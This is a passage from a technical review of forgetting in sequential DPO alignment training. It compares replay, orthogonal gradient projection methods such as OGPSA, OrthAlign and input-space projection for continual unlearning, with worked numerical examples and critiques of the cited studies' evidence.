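The measure used by Shenfeld and colleagues needs only prompts from the new task, yet it predicts damage on other tasks. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model on Stage 2 prompts may therefore protect the earlier preference indirectly by keeping the model from moving far, even though it does not restore the earlier margins. Bhandari and colleagues might have seen less damage if they had sampled their pairs from the Stage 1 model instead of using ready-made ones, but neither paper compared versions of DPO.

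### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, or training again on some of the earlier data. Ung and colleagues added replay as a third stage, after training on a capability task had reduced performance on a safety task. Retraining on 5% of the safety data, about 110 examples for ToxiGen and BBQ, nearly restored the original accuracy, with a small loss in performance on the capability task. When all the safety data was available, most of the recovery came within a few optimisation steps.

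The model relearned after the damage, so this result does not show whether the same examples would have prevented it. The 110 examples were also more training than they seem, because the model saw each one more than 100 times over 100 steps with the batch size of 128 given in the appendix. Without a comparison model that never had the original safety training, it is unclear how much the model recovered and how much it learned from scratch.

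In *LifeAlign*, Li and colleagues mixed old data into later training. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference datasets in sequence, including both halves of HH-RLHF. After each dataset, they added a random 20% of it to a fixed-size memory, which they combined with the next dataset. They also used the weighting that Truong and colleagues tested with $\gamma=2$, which concentrates training on pairs the model has not learned well. Finally, they filtered each stage's parameter update before adding it to the model.

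The table shows the scores that another language model gave the answers. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score from the end of training on that task to the end of the sequence.

| Method | Backward transfer | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | −9.21 | 39.72 |
| Gradient episodic memory | −10.47 | 45.15 |
| Plain replay | −6.66 | 49.11 |
| LifeAlign | +1.31 | 57.42 |
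| All tasks together | – | 57.01 |

Plain replay reduced forgetting by only about a quarter on this measure, though by two-thirds on the average of three measures, two of which count word overlap with reference answers. Most of LifeAlign's further improvement came from filtering the updates. With neither the weighting nor the filter, backward transfer was −7.02, close to the score for plain replay. Adding only the filter raised it to −0.01, while adding only the weighting raised it to −4.47. LifeAlign's success is therefore not mainly evidence for replay. Each task also included supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which may have caused some of the forgetting.

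Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory, which corrects only steps that oppose the old gradients, did little to reduce forgetting here. Much of the forgetting may not have come from opposing gradients. Alternatively, gradients computed from a small memory may have been too noisy to reveal the opposition, a problem that also affects Bhandari and colleagues' cosines.

Fernando and colleagues avoided a separate second stage with ALRIGHT, a method that randomly chooses a DPO batch or a supervised one before each step. In a simplified model, they prove that its distance from the best compromise shrinks towards zero as training continues. With Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 Turbo rated the sequentially trained models' answers above the dataset's in 57–66% of comparisons, against 86–88% for ALRIGHT, while MMLU scores differed by less than 3 points. Continued exposure to both objectives evidently helped,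 but win rates at the end of training do not measure how much the sequential models had lost during training.

### What successful replay proves

Replay works on damage from any source because the gradient of the earlier loss depends on the parameters' current values, not on how they reached them. In the one-parameter model, replaying the earlier data greatly reduced the loss whether the steps were random or all went the same way. If replay restores a preference in HH-RLHF, the original damage could therefore have come from opposing gradients, curvature, drift or a general increase in caution.

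Ordinary replay in sequential DPO not only restores earlier preferences but also trains them further. If the reference is the Stage 1 model, every replayed pair starts again with a weight of 0.5, so replay pushes its margin above the Stage 1 level. This gain could hide damage that Stage 2 is still doing.

Randomly labelling the replayed pairs would separate the two effects. Researchers could add some Stage 1 pairs to Stage 2, label each one at random every time it appeared, and use the Stage 1 model as the reference. The DPO loss on those pairs would then be lowest when the model's margins matched their Stage 1 values. Training on them would reinforce no preference, but it would pull the margins back whenever they rose above or fell below those values. If correctly labelled pairs preserved helpfulness and randomly labelled ones did not, the benefit of replay would come mostly from further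 training on the earlier preference.

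## What happens when updates are forced to be orthogonal

Replay can repair damage from any source, so its success is weak evidence about what caused the damage. Gradient projection is more selective because it removes only the part of each Stage 2 update that lies along gradients of the earlier objective. If most of the forgetting then disappears, the removed part was probably responsible, and the remaining forgetting gives a rough estimate of how much other mechanisms contribute. How well this inference holds depends on exactly what the projection removes.

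### One projection in three dimensions

Suppose a model has three parameters and the developers have stored two examples of the earlier objective. The loss gradients of these examples are $a=(1,2,0)$ and $b=(1,-2,0)$, and the Stage 2 gradient is $h=(0,3,4)$. The mean of $a$ and $b$ is $(1,0,0)$, so its cosine with $h$ is zero. Yet to first order, a Stage 2 step with learning rate 0.1 lowers the first example's loss by 0.6 and raises the second's by 0.6.

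A projection method works as follows:

1. It collects the earlier gradients, here $a$ and $b$.
2. It finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them. The first is $a$ scaled to length 1, $u_1=(0.447,\,0.894,\,0)$. Subtracting from $b$ its part along $u_1$ and rescaling the remainder gives $u_2=(0.894,\,-0.447,\,0)$. With hundreds of gradients, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that carry most of their squared length, and the method drops the others.
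3. It subtracts from the new gradient its part along each vector:

$$h-(h\cdot u_1)u_1-(h\cdot u_2)u_2=(0,3,4)-(1.2,\,2.4,\,0)-(-1.2,\,0.6,\,0)=(0,0,4).$$

A step along $(0,0,4)$ leaves both stored losses unchanged to first order. Projecting against the mean gradient alone would have removed nothing.

This protection covers only the stored examples, and only at the point where the method computed their gradients. The first step would raise the loss on an earlier, unstored example with gradient $(0,0,-1)$ by 0.4. Now suppose the first example's loss also contains a term $z^2$, where $z$ is the third parameter, initially zero. The projected step moves $z$ to −0.4 and raises that loss by 0.16. The example's gradient now has a third component of −0.8, which lies outside the stored directions, and a second identical step brings the total rise to 0.64.

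Within the stored directions, however, projection removes the effect of curvature as well as slope. In DPO, much of the curvature that a pair contributes lies along the gradient of its own margin. Suppose one stored loss has the Hessian $aa^\top$ and the other has $bb^\top$. The unprojected step then adds $\tfrac12\times0.1^2\times6^2=0.18$ to both losses, so their mean rises even though its slope along the step is zero. The projected step prevents this rise. If projection prevents the damage from Stage 2, that is evidence that the damage came from movement within those directions, but it does not establish that the damage was first-order.

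### Safety training with two protected directions

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, using their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), to try to preserve the models' existing abilities. They represented these abilities with two averaged gradients, one for helpfulness from 200 UltraFeedback examples and one for truthfulness from 200 examples contrasting correct with hallucinated answers. They recomputed both gradients every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

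Their headline measure averages relative changes, so a rise from 1.90% to 3.28% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, counts as a 73% gain. Raw percentage points are easier to interpret. The table gives the average loss across their six general-ability benchmarks and the score on StrongReject, which measures resistance to harmful requests.

| Model and training | Loss without projection | Loss with projection | Share surviving | StrongReject, without → with |
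|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 2.3 | 0.6 | 26% | 97.3 → 94.8 |
| Llama, DPO | 9.0 | 0.1 | 1% | 97.7 → 85.9 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 6.3 | 1.4 | 23% | 99.9 → 94.5 |
| Qwen, SFT | 3.3 | 1.2 | 38% | 90.5 → 87.4 |
| Qwen, DPO | 1.7 | 0.5 | 29% | 63.6 → 72.6 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 5.1 | 1.9 | 37% | 95.5 → 97.1 |

Projection prevented most of the loss in every run. The 1% figure understates the losses, because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. In that run, instruction following fell by 3.5 points with projection and 26.1 without it, while four other scores ended above their starting values. Blocking harmful movement alone should not raise scores above where they started, so projection evidently also changed training in other ways.

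The Llama models learned less resistance to harmful requests with projection, which could explain part of their smaller losses in general ability. But the last two Qwen runs learned more resistance with projection and still lost less general ability. Replay did worse on the trade-off between the two. When Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 general examples into Llama's DPO data, the model lost no general ability on average, but its StrongReject score barely moved from its starting value of 56.6.

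### Harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in sequence

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to sequential DPO. It trained LoRA adapters on Llama-3 and Mistral models, first for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, with about 10,000 examples for each. The method uses a singular value decomposition to rank the output directions of the first stage's finished weight change by strength, without collecting gradients. Later updates may use only the weakest $k$ directions. To choose $k$, the method artificially strengthens those directions and takes the largest $k$ that leaves the reward on harmlessness data nearly unchanged.

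The table compares final scores with those of plain DPO. The harmless score is the rate of harmless responses, the helpful score is a win rate, and the truthful score comes from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

| Model and later training data | Harmless, DPO → OrthAlign | Helpful, DPO → OrthAlign | Truthful, DPO → OrthAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 → 87.3 | 70.9 → 71.6 | 67.0 → 66.6 |
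| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 → 91.3 | 72.9 → 68.8 | 66.5 → 67.7 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1 → 78.0 | 72.9 → 75.5 | 66.6 → 65.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 → 88.1 | 73.2 → 67.1 | 66.0 → 65.3 |

Lin and colleagues report these final scores but not the harmlessness score after the first stage, so the amount of forgetting is unknown. If both methods started from the same first-stage model, which can have scored at most 100%, then in the first row OrthAlign lost at most 12.7 points and DPO at most 47.3, and OrthAlign's loss was at most 27% of DPO's. The same calculation gives upper limits of 18%, 30% and 20% for the other rows.

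Of the seven baselines, Knots, which merges separately trained adapters, came closest to OrthAlign on harmlessness with Llama-3, scoring 82.3 and 87.1. Its helpfulness scores were 8 to 9 points below OrthAlign's. Lou and colleagues' sequential method scored only 58.4 and 66.2 on harmlessness.

In a two-objective version, Lin and colleagues also varied the number of directions open to helpfulness training. The harmless rate was 93.8% with 12 directions and 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness hardly changed from 14 directions upward. More freedom for Stage 2 meant more damage to Stage 1, and this dose–response pattern is better evidence than a single comparison.

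The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. The proof is for protecting the directions in which a safety score curves most, and it assumes that the score's gradient lies within them. The algorithm instead protects the strongest output directions of an adapter, which may be different. As printed, the main theorem also limits how much a score can rise, even though higher is better, so it makes sense only if the score is a loss. The restriction applies to a layer's outputs, so the layer can still respond differently to old inputs, and later layers can mix the new output with the old.

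### Protecting a layer's inputs

Machine unlearning has a similar problem. When developers remove facts about certain people from a model over successive requests, each removal can disturb earlier ones or damage the model's general ability. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) projects each update away from stored gradients of earlier requests. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, this improved the balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping general ability.

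Storing gradients takes a lot of memory. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, store the main directions of each layer's inputs instead. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, the gradient on one token is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If $V$ holds the stored input directions as perpendicular unit columns, the projected gradient is

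$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^\top).$$

An update along $\tilde G$ has no effect on any input within those directions.

Orthogonal updates can preserve a model's output on an old example exactly. If the first layer's response to the old input is unchanged, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on up to the output, whatever the step size. Belieni and colleagues prove this under three conditions: the projection must apply to the actual parameter change, every trainable parameter must be a projected linear weight, and the stored directions must contain every layer input of the protected example. Adam breaks the first condition because its rescaling can bring back what the projection removed. Their experiments did not fully meet any of the conditions, since they projected before AdamW's rescaling, trained some other parameters without projection, and kept at most 256 directions per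 request.

Belieni and colleagues processed five requests in sequence with four unlearning methods, on Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. On TOFU, the loss in general ability between the end of the first request and the end of the fifth was 6% to 49% as large with projection as without it. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people that they ran only on the larger model, the range was 6% to 93%, so projection sometimes helped very little. With gradient ascent on the smaller model, utility on TOFU fell by 0.365 without projection and 0.065 with it. Part of that difference arose because the projected model unlearned less. It still reproduced 63% of the target tokens, compared with 30% for the unprojected model. With negative preference optimisation, a gentler method, the projected model forgot more of the target facts and also kept more general ability. Each comparison used a single seed,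 and the projected and unprojected versions were tuned separately.

### Projecting on both sides of a layer

In image classifiers, Peng and colleagues found that protecting inputs leaves much of the damage in place. The inner product of an old and a new token gradient is a product of two overlaps:

$$\langle \delta_1x_1^\top,\ \delta_2x_2^\top\rangle=(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)(x_1\cdot x_2).$$

Ordinary projection reduces the input overlap, but not to zero if it stores only the main input directions. If an input overlap of 0.1 remains and the output overlap is 0.8, their product is 0.08. Peng and colleagues' backward gradient projection (backGP) also removes the main directions of the old $\delta$. If that lowers the output overlap to 0.1, the product falls to 0.01.

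Backward projection (backGP) was added to three existing projection methods, and each was trained on three sequences of 10 to 25 image classification tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 12 percentage points with ordinary projection, 9 with an added regulariser that keeps weight matrices from becoming low-rank, and 0.9 with both the regulariser and backGP. The paper's headline figure of 10.8% less forgetting therefore includes the regulariser's effect, and backGP alone accounts for 8.1 points. BackGP also lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks by about 2 points. The comparison did not include the same network trained without projection, so it doesn't show what share of forgetting ordinary projection had already prevented.

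Peng and colleagues had traced more of the damage to curvature than to the slope. Input projection cut the alignment of updates with sensitive directions from about 1,000 times the random level to about 100 times, so it can evidently work by reducing curvature damage. Peng and colleagues also warn that a method's success does not establish what caused the forgetting, since the method may suppress a supposed cause but reduce forgetting by some unrelated route.

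### Why projection can help when the cosine is near zero

If the gradients of two objectives are already nearly orthogonal, projection should remove almost nothing. Bhandari and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.007 in HH-RLHF. At that value, projecting against the one earlier gradient would remove 0.005% of the update's squared length. Rao and Rachuri tried this kind of projection in joint DPO training with near-orthogonal gradients. They used Yu and colleagues' method, which projects only when a cosine is negative, and it failed to preserve the gains in image understanding.

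A new gradient can be nearly orthogonal to the mean of the earlier gradients and still overlap substantially with the subspace they span. Suppose the earlier examples have 25 perpendicular gradients of equal length, and the new gradient has a cosine of +0.1 with 13 of them and −0.1 with the other 12. Its cosine with their mean is only 0.02, but the subspace they span contains $25\times0.1^2=25\%$ of its squared length. To first order, the gains and losses on individual examples nearly cancel in the mean. Accuracy can still fall if pairs with small margins lose them while pairs with large margins gain more, and curvature within the subspace can also raise the mean loss. This fits the PKU-SafeRLHF run, in which helpful accuracy fell while the mean margin rose. First-order effects of this kind cannot by themselves explain a fall in the mean margin, as in HH-RLHF, because by construction they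 nearly cancel in the mean.

Sun and colleagues projected against only two averaged gradients, so their results need a different explanation. When they merged the two into one on Qwen, the instruction-following score fell from 63.4 to 61.0 and the other scores changed less, so most of the benefit did not depend on a richer subspace. Averaging over many examples reduces noise, which could reveal an overlap that small batches hide. A small overlap that keeps the same sign also adds up over a run, and projection removes it at every step. Either possibility would make direct gradient opposition a larger cause than the measured cosines suggest, at least for general abilities under safety training.

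### Whether the protected directions matter

Projection might also help simply by making the model's weights change less or making the model learn less. Projecting out the same number of random directions would test this, as would an unprojected run with the same total weight change. None of these studies includes the random-direction control among its main results, though it matters more for some than for others.

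A control with random directions would almost certainly show no benefit for OGPSA, because removing two random directions from billions would barely change the update. OGPSA's consistent benefit in six comparisons must therefore come from the choice of directions. The control matters more for OrthAlign, which confines updates to a dozen or two directions in layers with thousands of outputs. A random subspace of that size would also avoid most of what Stage 1 had built, so without the control one can't tell whether the singular value decomposition matters or whether any severe restriction would work.

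Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence on total movement. They recorded the length of the updates and found that neither forward nor backward projection changed it much, so less movement does not explain their results. The studies of language models don't include a comparable check in their main results.

A student project shows why such controls are needed. Won, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, trained a Mistral model on preference pairs and projected the gradient of the chosen response against that of the rejected one. Their method used no gradient from the earlier training, yet the model lost up to 99% less accuracy on eight benchmarks than with DPO. They attribute this to keeping the chosen responses likely, which DPO often fails to do. The improvement evidently did not require orthogonality to the earlier objective.

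### Projections that go out of date

Springer and colleagues object that a fixed projection is only a "snapshot solution", because the sensitive directions rotate as the model's parameters change. They argue that the curvature of the new loss will bend the training path back into those directions unless the method keeps updating its projection.

The objection is partly right, because a projection at the first step alone does nothing to stop bending. But a fixed projection at every step keeps the displacement out of the stored directions, as long as it applies to the actual parameter change. In the two-parameter model of path bending, where the old loss depends only on $y$, removing the $y$ component of every step keeps the old loss at zero. With such a projection, only the rotation of the sensitive directions can cause harm. Springer and colleagues treat that rotation as a minor correction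 in their theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it makes fixed projections fail.

In practice, a fixed projection lost some of its value. Sun and colleagues ran DPO on Qwen for about 78 steps without recomputing their two gradients, and the SimpleQA score ended at 1.50%, compared with 3.35% when they recomputed the gradients every five steps and 1.57% without projection. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, was higher with the fixed projection, at 74.9% against 72.8%, so the protection did not fail on every benchmark. The fixed version also used a single early batch for each gradient, whereas recomputing drew new batches each time. Some of the benefit of recomputing may therefore come from seeing more of the earlier data rather than from tracking the model as it changes.

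The input projection of Belieni and colleagues avoids the problem for any example that the stored directions cover completely, because the inputs to every layer then stay the same. But each stored direction leaves less room for new learning. At 256 directions per request, a layer with 2,048 inputs could have none left for new updates after eight requests. Recomputing gradients avoids this limit but requires keeping some of the earlier data, which developers could also use for replay.
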